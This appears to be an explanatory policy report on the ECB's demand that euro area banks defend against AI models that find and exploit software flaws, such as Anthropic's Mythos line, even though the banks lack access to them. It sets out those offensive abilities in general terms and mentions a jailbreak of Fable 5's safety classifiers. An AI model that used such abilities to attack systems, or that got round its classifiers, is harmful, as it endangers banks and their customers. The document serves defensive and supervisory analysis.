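# Cybersecurity expectations for banks facing AI models they cannot access

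## How a model that banks could not use became a supervisory problem

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, which it calls significant institutions, checking that they are sound and follow the rules. National authorities supervise the rest. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations, including some US banks, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them. No euro area bank received it. The ECB still told its banks to prepare for attackers with similar tools, and in July it asked each significant institution for an action plan by 31 October.

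A Joint Supervisory Team of ECB and national staff monitors each significant institution throughout the year. It requests information, draws on inspections and stress tests, and tells the bank what to fix. Much of this work assesses whether the bank has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet withdrawals. In the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), an interview of 13 May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, argued that strong finances are not enough, because a bank must also keep serving its customers during a cyberattack. Supervisors call this ability operational resilience. Their published supervisory expectations are not binding, but EU legislation, chiefly the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), imposes binding duties on technology.

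### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

All large software contains mistakes. Most cause a crash or a wrong figure on a screen, but some let an outsider do things the designers never intended, such as reading customer records or taking control of the machine. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and so is a careless setting, like an unchanged default password. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a vulnerability to break in. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have patched.

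Such flaws can go unnoticed for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, describes a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another vulnerability, in the video encoding and decoding program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have since patched both. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and a bank will usually test a change before applying it to its payment systems. Until the bank installs the patch, its software has a flaw that anyone who studies the patch can find.

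Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities in the same way. Both read the code, look for mistakes and often write an exploit. A defender does this to prove that a mistake matters, since a bank with thousands of suspected flaws needs to know which of them really let someone in, while an attacker goes on to use the exploit. A model that can do this work is therefore dual-use, and it is hard to tell from a request which group sent it. Anthropic wrote in June that queries which help security professionals could be dangerous if malicious actors could make them too. A developer that wants to supply defenders but not attackers can restrict who gets the model or what the model will answer. Anthropic did both during 2026, and both measures also shut out some legitimate defenders. The result is an access gap, in which some firms or countries can use the model to find their own flaws and others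 cannot.

### The abilities that worried the ECB

Elderson described Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's restricted Mythos line, as "a game-changer in cybersecurity". He gave three reasons.

One claim was that the model could discover and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, at a speed and scale beyond earlier tools. Anthropic had likewise reported in April that the model found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. The change matters to a bank because few people used to have the skill to find such flaws, and many flaws did no damage for years for that reason alone.

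He also said that Mythos Preview could quickly combine seemingly minor vulnerabilities into a serious attack, work that had previously taken teams of experts several days. One flaw might reveal where a program keeps its data in memory, and another might let a user overwrite a small part of that memory. Neither is enough to break into the system, but the two together may be. In Anthropic's example, the model chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's rights to complete control of the machine. Banks commonly patch severe vulnerabilities first and leave minor ones for later, which is no longer safe if an attacker can combine minor ones into a serious attack.

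The last ability lets attackers use a patch to develop an exploit. Comparing the software before and after the patch shows which code changed, and so where the flaw was. An attacker can then write an exploit for that flaw and use it on anyone who has not yet installed the patch. This process used to take weeks, but Elderson put the time with Mythos Preview at hours or even less.

Elderson said he was relying on the ECB's "current understanding". The banks he supervised could not try the model, and much of the public evidence at that point came from the company that had built it, so whether independent measurements support the description is a separate question. Timing added to his sense of urgency, because he thought the period before such abilities spread was "likely short, maybe even very short". Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, forecast that many other AI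 companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, a euro area bank could be attacked with such a model before it could use one itself, which is why Elderson told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction".

### Who could use which version

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic named eleven partners, nearly all from the technology industry. JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, and Anthropic later put the total at roughly 50. The selection favoured those who write widely used software over those who, like banks, mostly receive repairs to it. There is a good reason for this, since one repair to an operating system protects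 everyone who runs it.

In late April, Reuters reported that Bank of America had been in the programme from the start (Cyprus Mail, 2026). The Reuters journalists Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain added that other US banks had since said they had access. In the same reporting, one unnamed person expected European banks to get the model within days, and another expected it within days or weeks. Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have it.

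Neither forecast came true. On 13 May Elderson said that euro area banks "currently do not have access to Mythos". Later that month The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that talks between Brussels and Anthropic had been stalled for weeks and that Spain called them deadlocked. Meanwhile, BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, had begun helping the French AI company Mistral develop a counterpart to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

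The programme grew fourfold on 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said the new group covered industries including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but declined to name the members. IDM, an Australian trade publication, relayed a Financial Times list of countries that included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, all in the euro area. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted that the Financial Times also reported NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the newcomers.

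By early June OpenAI, like Anthropic, was choosing which defenders could use its stronger cyber models, and it vetted security researchers and organisations before giving them access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) compared this two-tier system with Anthropic's.

On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When a Fable 5 user asked about cybersecurity, the classifiers passed the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. A bank in Frankfurt or Madrid could therefore use Fable 5 to write software, but could not use it to hunt for exploitable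 flaws the way a Glasswing partner could use Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company had set the classifiers conservatively and that they might also divert some legitimate security work.

Even this lasted only three days, until the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order, an export-control directive, also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own staff, and that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department.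 The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and some early users kept access to the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, lists two American companies among them, the industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA lost its access. After the episode, a European bank's access depended on the US government as well as the developer, because the government might cut off a foreign customer the same afternoon the developer approved it.

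US organisations were the first to regain access. On 26 June Anthropic said it could restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026). Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 to the public. British banks, which had also heard in April that Mythos was coming, still did not have it on 14 July, according to Seers' *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*.

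From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 indirectly, by having it scan their code through a product called Claude Security. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the customer receives a list of findings, each with a category of weakness, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, but cannot ask the model questions or request an exploit. The announcement mentions no restriction by country, but it limits scans to code that the customer owns, and much of the code a bank runs belongs to its suppliers.

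On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He added that the agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

Since 6 October organisations have been able to apply for the Mythos line without waiting for an invitation. Anthropic opened it to members of its Cyber Verification Program, starting with Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

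| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems, such as interbank transfer infrastructure | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

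The rules list no country restrictions. Organisations apply with their legal name, address and business registration number, which any euro area bank can supply. The rules do not include figures on how many banks have applied, or from where.

### Whether any euro area bank has direct access

As of 5 December 2026, no euro area bank had publicly confirmed direct access to any version of Mythos, and Anthropic had not named any that had it. Direct access here means that a bank's own staff can give the model tasks, so it excludes scans that Claude Security runs for a customer.

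Whether euro area banks have access is less clear than it was in May, when Elderson said outright that they had none. Anthropic has kept the members of the June group secret, but the Financial Times reported that some are in euro area countries. Since October a bank could also have joined through the verification programme without telling anyone. Banks' silence proves little either way, because they tend not to discuss their security suppliers. When S&P Global asked Deutsche Bank about Mythos in May, the bank declined to comment on "individual suppliers or specific AI models". It is quite possible that a few euro area banks now have the model, but none had it when the ECB first told them that lack of access was no excuse.

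Press reports have made the situation look better than it was by conflating different kinds of access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), published in September, concerned access for only ENISA, a public cybersecurity agency. ENISA can test Mythos 5 and share what it learns, but it does not supervise banks, and its access does not let a bank in Milan use the model to scan its own payment system.

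A supervisor with access to the model could check claims about the threat for itself and judge what is reasonable to ask of a bank, though the bank would still have to find its own flaws by other means. In his May interview, Elderson said that the ECB was keeping itself informed through other authorities and the financial industry, and he did not mention supervisors running Mythos themselves. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, was due to receive a briefing rather than access. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would meet the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also Governor of the Bank of England, and outline the threats that Mythos posed to financial institutions. Such a briefing can help a supervisor understand which threats to worry about,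 but it does not identify vulnerabilities in any particular bank.

The gap has narrowed since the spring, but Elderson also warned of more capable models arriving in quick succession, and any of them may at first be limited to another short list of approved users. Any authority whose banks are left off such a list has to work out, as the ECB had to in May 2026, what it may demand of a bank that cannot run the model it must defend against.

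## Does lack of access excuse a bank from acting?

Elderson's answer on 13 May was no. He added that missing access made it "even more critical that banks step up and act now", so in his view a bank without Mythos has more reason to hurry than a bank with it. The ECB interview gives his reasons in a few sentences and leaves one assumption unspoken. With that assumption filled in, the argument runs:

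1. Attackers will probably soon have AI models that find and exploit vulnerabilities as well as Mythos Preview does.
2. Those attackers threaten a bank whether or not it has such a model itself.
3. Useful defences exist that do not need the model.
4. A bank ought to take the useful precautions within its power against serious harm that it can foresee.
5. A bank without the model therefore ought to take those precautions now. It cannot use the model to find its flaws before attackers do, so it depends more heavily on its other defences, and the missing access raises the urgency.

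The first three premises are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. The fourth is normative, and Elderson left only that one unstated, presumably because few bankers would deny it. A bank holds other people's money and processes their payments, and those people have no say in its security budget. Elderson said banks' measures should be in line with DORA, but the moral claim would hold even without that regulation.

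### How well the premises hold up

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, gave a reason to share Elderson's view that attackers will catch up soon. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), developers had trained these models to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it. Other developers whose models program well may therefore end up with models that can find weaknesses too, and a developer who aims for that skill may get more of it. Attackers might also gain unauthorised access to a restricted model, a possibility the ECB raised as well, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*.

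The argument for acting now does not depend on knowing when attackers will have the model. Elderson said in a speech on 3 June, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), that resilience takes several years of investment in people, systems and governance. A bank that waits for proof that attackers have the model will therefore start too late. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to bank chief executives on 7 July that the new models bring no entirely new risks but make existing ones faster and larger. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), asked mostly for defences that banks already needed against ordinary criminals, so little of the money will be wasted if the forecast is wrong.

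Having the model changes how exposed a bank is, because the bank can use it to find and fix its own flaws. In May the Reuters journalists Burger and Becker wrote that large US banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged. Those fixes presumably made the banks safer. The premise about exposure is therefore true only in the weaker form given above, that lacking the model does not protect a bank from an attacker who has it. Elderson's claim about urgency relies on the difference that the model makes.

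The best single example supporting the premise that other defences work is curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. Project Glasswing found thousands of vulnerabilities elsewhere but, as CPO Magazine reported, only one new one in curl's roughly 170,000 lines of code. Curl's developers had already spent months searching the code with other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, and had fixed more than 200 bugs. This fits Elderson's view better than CPO Magazine's conclusion that access to the latest models is crucial, because the developers used tools other than Mythos and left little for it to find. However, curl is only one program and is small compared with a bank's systems. Its developers can also change any line of its code, while banks depend on suppliers for much of their software.

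A bank does not need Mythos to find weaknesses that its supervisor has already described to it in writing. The ECB ran a cyber resilience stress test on 109 banks in 2024. Elderson said that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of its findings by June 2026, which left more than a quarter open. Buch told banks to close such findings without delay.

The ESRB concluded that there is not yet a fully effective way to mitigate the risk, and that individual banks' efforts will probably fall short where many firms share the same vulnerable software. But a bank that can reduce the risk should still do so, even if it cannot remove it.

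### What impossibility excuses

Moral philosophers widely accept that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, a principle usually associated with Immanuel Kant and often shortened to "ought implies can". (The law has related principles, which work differently.) If one demand is impossible, the principle removes that obligation but leaves the person's others unchanged.

If the ECB had told banks in May to test their payment systems with Mythos, no euro area bank could have done so, and none would have been at fault. The same principle rules out some demands that do not name the model. A bank cannot promise to find every flaw that Mythos would find, and it may be unable to match the security of a competitor that has the model. Anthropic opened applications for the Mythos line in October, so a supervisor can now reasonably ask whether a bank has applied. It still cannot fault the bank if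 Anthropic rejects the application, because Anthropic makes that decision, in some cases in consultation with the US government.

A bank without Mythos can still patch its software. The software's maker supplies the patch, and the bank needs staff to test it, a way to install it and permission to interrupt a service during installation. The bank can also segment its network, which means dividing it so that an intruder who breaks into one part cannot easily reach the rest. Segmentation limits the damage whichever vulnerability let the intruder in, so the bank does not have to know about it beforehand. Buch did not mention Mythos in her letter, and she proposed AI-based scanning tools only "where appropriate" and after a bank had assessed their risks.

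A bank may also have too many flaws to fix at once. Elderson said that banks must fix "right away" even flaws they once thought minor. But if a bank can safely make 100 urgent changes a week and receives 300, it cannot make them all, even though it could make any one of them. The ESRB expects roughly this situation, in which banks defend against some attacks while knowingly leaving themselves open to others. Taken literally, then, some banks cannot do what Elderson demands. They still have a duty to fix the most dangerous flaws first and to build up the capacity to fix more. Buch's letter is closer to this, since she wrote of rapid but "risk-based" repairs that keep systems stable.

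Some banks will have caused their own inability to patch. A bank that still runs a system whose maker stopped issuing patches years ago cannot patch it today, but could have replaced it earlier. People are usually blamed for an inability they brought on themselves, and the bank can still start on a replacement. Where replacement is not feasible, Buch asked for additional protections around the old system. High cost does not make action impossible. Elderson admitted that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to find the IT budget but called this "no reason for inaction".

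Building codes rest on similar reasoning. The owner of an apartment block in an earthquake zone cannot produce an earthquake to test the building, but the code still requires the owner to brace the walls. Engineers have specified protective work that the owner can do and an inspector can measure. A supervisor that asks for segmented networks and tested backups is trying to do the same for banks.

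The building code comparison fails in an important respect because attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose the weakest targets. In June Elderson said that years of better security at banks had raised the "price of admission" and led many attackers to turn to less prepared sectors. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, criminals with frontier AI models mostly attack smaller banks and crypto firms with weak security. A bank's safety thus depends partly on how its security compares with that of other banks, and if a competitor uses Mythos to fix its weaknesses, attackers may turn to a bank that could not. Another difference is that attackers can learn from repairs by studying patches. Both differences strengthen Elderson's case for haste and make the access gap more harmful than the comparison suggests.

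### Spending money without knowing the flaws

Most of the public objections have come from central bankers and commentators, while banks have said little. In April Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that "everyone" was trying to get access, according to GMT8 Press' *Deutsche Bank CEO* (2026). The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026), which represents national banking associations, published the conclusions of a board meeting on 22 May that discussed frontier AI models. The board wanted every firm in the supply chain to address the risks. It also wanted predictable rules, because banks plan their technology spending many years ahead. It did not ask for access to Mythos or dispute the ECB's demand.

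A bank with a fixed budget has to decide which systems to repair, and it may choose badly if it does not know what an attacker's model would find. Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, told the Reuters journalist Becker on 29 April that the banks he had met were well aware of the threat, but without access they could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Ignazio Angeloni (2026) made a similar argument in *AI’s Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, a commentary for Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking. He wrote that to limit the risks Mythos had revealed, "one must have access to the software".

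The objection is strongest for software that a bank writes itself. Glasswing partners' repairs to shared software reach every bank that uses it, but nobody outside a bank is likely to search that bank's own code or settings. Mythos gives a bank a list of the flaws there, and without that list the bank could spend a year strengthening the wrong system.

Banks without access can still learn something from those that have it. Elderson suggested watching how banks with access changed their priorities. In late May the ECB invited a US bank that had been testing Mythos to brief euro area banks on some of its findings, according to CPO Magazine, which did not name the bank. A bank can learn from such a briefing which types of system tend to fail, but not which of its own systems will. Buch promised that the ECB would compare all the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

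A bank also knows, or can find out, which systems it could not operate without and which face the internet. Buch told banks to start with the internet-facing ones. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs told CPO Magazine that the damage would be greatest in old systems that are hard to patch, and a bank can list those without any model. Banks can also hire human testers as a partial substitute, which even Angeloni's wording allows for. He wrote that nothing finds vulnerabilities better than a hacker, "whether a piece of software or a human being". Human testers will be slower than Mythos and will miss flaws that it would catch, but they can examine the code that no outsider searches.

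Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's outgoing vice-president, gave the objection some support. He judged euro area banks broadly unready, partly because they did not know what the new models could do, and CPO Magazine linked that lack of knowledge to the lack of access. This may explain why a bank was slow to act in April, but it is a much weaker explanation in December, after the ECB's interviews, meetings and letter.

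When assigning blame, a supervisor should consider whether a bank knew about the particular flaw. If a bank spends sensibly on its most exposed systems and Mythos later reveals a serious flaw somewhere else, the bank has a good defence. It would not have that defence if it had postponed all its spending until it could see Mythos' results, because many of the measures open to it would have helped whatever the results were.

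### Whether the burden is fair

Joachim Nagel, the Bundesbank's president and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, objected to the access gap on competition grounds. At a conference in Rome on 21 April, he said he wanted wider access "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The ESRB later warned that restricted access could give financial firms outside the EU a significant competitive advantage.

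Supervision differed between the US and the euro area, as did access. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported on 29 May that US regulators had set no formal expectations on the subject. Euro area banks faced such expectations without access to Mythos, which some US banks already had. Burger and Becker reported in mid-May that Japan's three largest banks would also probably be cleared to work with the model in about two weeks.

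Banks with access do not necessarily have less work, because they have to repair what the model finds. The US banks with access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses. But they know which repairs matter, so each dollar they spend probably buys more safety. A euro area bank without access has to spend more broadly to reach the same level of safety, and may not be able to reach it. The complaint about unequal burdens is correct to that extent.

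A bank owes security to its customers, who had no part in deciding who got Mythos. If an attacker empties a customer's account or stops a company paying its staff, the loss is the same whether or not a bank in New York had better tools. Unfair treatment gives the bank a grievance against Anthropic and, since June, the US government, which decide on access, but it does not entitle the bank to make its depositors bear the consequences.

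The ECB also has obligations of fairness, but only over what it controls. Although it could not provide the model, it could free up some of the time banks need for the extra work. Buch moved the deadline for the annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This gives banks modest relief but does not narrow the gap with US banks.

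Fairness within the euro area may be harder to achieve. The ESRB pointed out that some costs, such as software licences, security staff and dealing with regulators, are largely fixed, so they burden small banks more than large ones. It suggested extending existing industry schemes so that banks could respond to frontier AI models together. Elderson accepted that defences are uneven but insisted that every bank must reach a sufficient level, and he noted that current profits gave banks room to invest. His reply justifies a common minimum, since customers of a small bank need their money as much as anyone else, but it does not justify asking a small bank for everything that a large one can afford.

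### Demanding what the supervisor cannot test

The ECB itself lacked access to the model for most of 2026. Its president, Christine Lagarde, acknowledged in early May that this put it at a disadvantage in studying defences, as Burger and Becker noted. A commentary in the French technology publication ActuIA objected that "Frankfurt holds a framework, not a tool." ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) argues that the ECB can demand plans, deadlines and tests under DORA, but cannot give banks the vulnerability detector it wants them to use.

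This objection misdescribes the ECB's demand, since neither Elderson nor Buch told banks to use Mythos. A narrower version is more troubling. A supervisor that has never run the model must rely on others to understand the threat, so it may demand too much or too little without knowing which. Becker cited a survey that found authorities lag well behind financial firms in adopting AI and lack data on the harms it causes.

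A supervisor without access to the AI model can still use records and tests to check whether a bank keeps an accurate inventory of its software, installs patches by its own deadlines and can restore its systems from backups. It is harder to judge whether a three-day patching deadline is short enough, because that depends on how quickly a real attacker could write an exploit. The ESRB acknowledged this problem when it wrote that authorities might have to adapt how they calibrate their expectations as the models develop.

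A supervisor in this position can say confidently that banks should patch faster, but it has weaker grounds for setting an exact deadline and can treat any deadline as provisional. Since September it has also been able to consult ENISA, which is better informed.

Angeloni wanted the ECB to go further and lead a one-off review of banks, with technical help from Anthropic if possible. The results would feed into the annual assessment that sets each bank's requirements. The review would give the ECB its own evidence, but Anthropic's help would make the ECB dependent on a company with a commercial interest in how powerful its model appears. Angeloni remarked that in the software market "dangerous" means effective, which helps sales. Whether or not developers have overstated the threat, a supervisor should not let a developer be the only judge of what banks need.

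### Pressure on the wrong party

If the ECB tells banks that they can and must cope without Mythos, Anthropic and the governments involved may feel less need to provide it. Two weeks before Elderson's interview, Theurer had instead pressed for access. He told Becker that the European Commission and European governments should officially ask Anthropic, or rather the United States, to share the technology. He warned that companies might otherwise become dependent on help from the state. it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos* summarised his view as banks being "defenceless" without access, which is stronger than the Reuters quotation that such banks find themselves "in very difficult waters".

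Theurer did not tell banks to wait, and his position is compatible with Elderson's. A bank can have a duty to protect its customers while a government has a duty to seek better tools for the bank, and neither duty reduces the other. European officials pursued both. CPO Magazine wrote that the Commission and finance ministers were petitioning Anthropic while the ECB was questioning banks. In June Lagarde planned to write to bank chief executives to demand serious investment, and called for global AI governance modelled on Cold War nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

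Some access followed from June onwards, so the ECB's message to banks did not end the campaign for it. This does not show whether access would have come sooner if the ECB had declared that banks could not defend themselves without the model. But such a declaration would have signalled to attackers that Europe's largest banks were easy targets, and it would have given slow banks a reason to stay slow.

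The objection is still a fair warning about how supervisors present their demands, because a government that hears only that banks are preparing may conclude that they have what they need. The ESRB guarded against this by stating that effective protection also requires action from AI providers, software makers and public authorities. Buch placed responsibility "primarily" with banks' own management and mentioned the ECB's work in the G7 and other international bodies, but she did not write that banks also needed access to the models. The omission is understandable in a letter to bank chief executives, because they cannot grant access. Anthropic and governments can, so the ECB would have to make the case to them.

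## What the law lets a supervisor demand

The ECB can force a bank without Mythos to strengthen its defences only where EU law provides the power. The binding duties come mainly from DORA and its technical standards, which had applied for more than a year when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Elderson's interview and Buch's letter create no new legal duties.

### Which texts bind a bank

| Text | Who issues it | Does it bind a bank? |
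|---|---|---|
| DORA | European Parliament and Council | Yes, almost every bank in the EU |
| Technical standards under DORA | European Commission | Yes, almost every bank in the EU |
| Supervisory decision | ECB | Yes, but only the bank named in it |
| Letter or guide | ECB | No |

DORA is an EU regulation, so it binds banks directly, without the need for a national law. Article 46 makes the ECB responsible for enforcing it at significant institutions, while national authorities enforce it at other banks. DORA leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets draft these standards, and the Commission adopts them. The most important one here is Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which is as binding on banks as DORA itself.

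The ECB can issue a supervisory decision that turns a general duty to protect systems into an order to divide a particular network by a particular date. A guide cannot do this, because it sets out how the ECB interprets and applies binding rules. Elderson explained in his May interview with the ECB that binding obligations come from EU regulations, or from EU directives once countries have written them into national law.

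Buch's letter of 7 July belongs in the same category as the guides. Buch "expects" and is "calling on" banks to act, and she offers specific measures "for consideration". She refers to DORA but cites none of its articles, and she mentions no ECB enforcement power or penalty. She sent the same text to every significant institution, without finding that any of them had broken a rule. The ECB used similarly mild language four months later. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a 9 November meeting with euro area finance ministers, states that banks "were asked" to submit their plans.

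A bank that sent nothing in reply to the letter by 31 October and also refused to describe its cyber risks might still breach Article 6(3) of DORA, which requires banks to give their supervisor complete and up-to-date information on their technology risks on request. The ECB would find a breach much harder to show if the bank described those risks fully but declined to write an action plan.

### DORA duties that cover an unseen threat

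Several of DORA's articles are broad enough to cover an attacker's AI model that a bank has never used, although DORA contains no rules specifically on frontier AI models.

Article 5 makes a bank's management body, in practice its board, ultimately responsible for technology risk. The board must approve the bank's resilience strategy, provide an appropriate budget and review it periodically. Its members must also keep their knowledge current enough to understand the risk. Directors can learn what AI models do from public reports and the bank's own specialists, so they must meet this duty even if Anthropic has denied the bank access to its model.

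Article 8 requires banks to identify all sources of technology risk "on a continuous basis", assess the cyber threats and vulnerabilities relevant to their systems, and, at least once a year, review the scenarios they plan for. The duty to identify "all sources" makes more sense if a source is something like "attackers who can turn a patch into an exploit within hours", which a bank can list without knowing which of its programs they would target. Read literally, the duty would require banks to list flaws that nobody has found yet, which is impossible.

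Article 13 requires banks to have staff who gather information on vulnerabilities and threats, and to monitor "relevant technological developments" continuously. It also requires up-to-date risk management against "current or new forms of cyber-attacks". An attack that relies on a frontier AI model is a new form of attack whether or not the target owns the model, so the risk-management requirement applies even if the monitoring requirement covers only technology the bank itself deploys. A bank's lawyer might argue for that narrower reading because the sentence on monitoring mentions the effects of "the deployment of such new technologies".

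Articles 24 to 27 cover testing. Each year a bank must test all systems that support its critical or important functions. These are functions, such as payments, whose failure would seriously harm the bank's business or its customers. The bank must take account of "the evolving landscape of ICT risk" (information and communication technology) when choosing tests. The tests suggested in Article 25 include vulnerability scans, penetration tests and, "where feasible", reviews of source code. Banks selected by their supervisor must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, a controlled attack on live systems, at least every three years. Significant institutions may use only external testers for this test. Article 27 requires those testers to have expertise, certification or a code of conduct, and insurance. It does not require any particular software, so testers can qualify without Mythos and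 get no special status for having it.

All of this is subject to proportionality under Article 4, which has banks apply the rules on risk management according to their size, their overall risk profile and the nature, scale and complexity of their activities. Article 4 does not list the tools a bank has managed to obtain. If anything, lacking access to the models counts against the bank, because being unable to find its own flaws makes its risk profile worse.

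None of these duties depends on the bank having the attacker's tool. The closest thing to an exception is the qualification "where feasible", which helps a bank that cannot read a supplier's source code, but the bank must still carry out the other kinds of test.

DORA does not give a bank any right to the tool either. Under Article 45, financial firms "may" exchange information about threats within trusted groups but do not have to, so a firm can keep what it has learned from Mythos to itself. The ECB can demand information from banks and the companies to which they have outsourced work, but not from a developer merely because its model could help a bank. Even if it could, information about a model would not give a bank permission to use it.

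### Weekly scans and self-set deadlines

DORA's language is general, but its technical standards set specific scanning frequencies. Article 10 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, as published on EUR-Lex, requires automated vulnerability scans "on at least a weekly basis" of everything that supports critical or important functions. For other systems, the bank sets the frequency according to their importance and risk. A May 2025 correction to the regulation changed a provision on incident management, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), but did not change these rules.

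An ordinary automated scanner satisfies the weekly scanning rule. It compares the software on a machine with a list of known vulnerabilities and checks for unsafe settings, so it will usually miss the zero-days that a model like Mythos finds. A bank can therefore comply fully with the rule and remain exposed to attacks that use them. The other duties partly address this, because a bank that knows its scanner misses zero-days has identified a risk that it must manage in some other way, for example by segmenting its network.

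The bank must set its own deadlines for patches, as no fixed deadline applies. It must also have a procedure for escalating cases where it cannot meet those deadlines, and emergency procedures for urgent patches. It must rank patches by how critical the vulnerability is, how important the affected system is and how exposed that system is to attack.

The regulation allows a bank to fix a serious flaw in its online banking on Monday and a trivial one in an isolated archive a month later. Elderson asked for more in a May interview, when he wanted even vulnerabilities once thought minor "fixed right away". But the bank has to keep its ranking of flaws accurate, and a ranking from 2024 may be out of date if attackers can now combine minor flaws.

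The same regulation allows some risk to remain. Under Article 3, a bank must list the risks it has decided to accept, justify each one and check at least yearly whether the reasons still hold. A bank may have accepted an unpatched system in 2024 because exploiting the flaw would have taken a team of experts several weeks. If a model can do it in hours, that reason no longer holds, and the bank needs to find a new justification or fix the flaw.

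### What the ECB can order, and what it can fine

The ECB's supervisory powers come from Regulation 1024/2013, which created the system of joint European banking supervision. Under Article 10, in the version on EUR-Lex, the ECB can demand all the information it needs for its work from a bank, which cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. For one-off requests, a related regulation, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, requires the ECB to specify what it wants, set a reasonable time limit and first take account of what national authorities already hold. Articles 11 and 12 of Regulation 1024/2013 let the ECB examine records, question staff and inspect the premises, if necessary without warning.

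Article 16 provides the power to order changes, but only on one of three grounds:

- the bank is breaching its legal requirements;
- the ECB has evidence that the bank will probably breach them within the next 12 months;
- the ECB's review of the bank shows that its arrangements, capital and liquidity do not ensure that it manages and covers its risks soundly.

If one of these applies, the ECB can require the bank to strengthen its processes or reduce the risk in its systems. It can also demand a plan for returning to compliance, set a deadline and require improvements to the plan. It can raise the bank's capital requirement, restrict parts of its business or remove board members who do not meet the legal standards for the job. Buch also asked for a plan, but it was to prepare for a growing threat, and she did not invoke Article 16.

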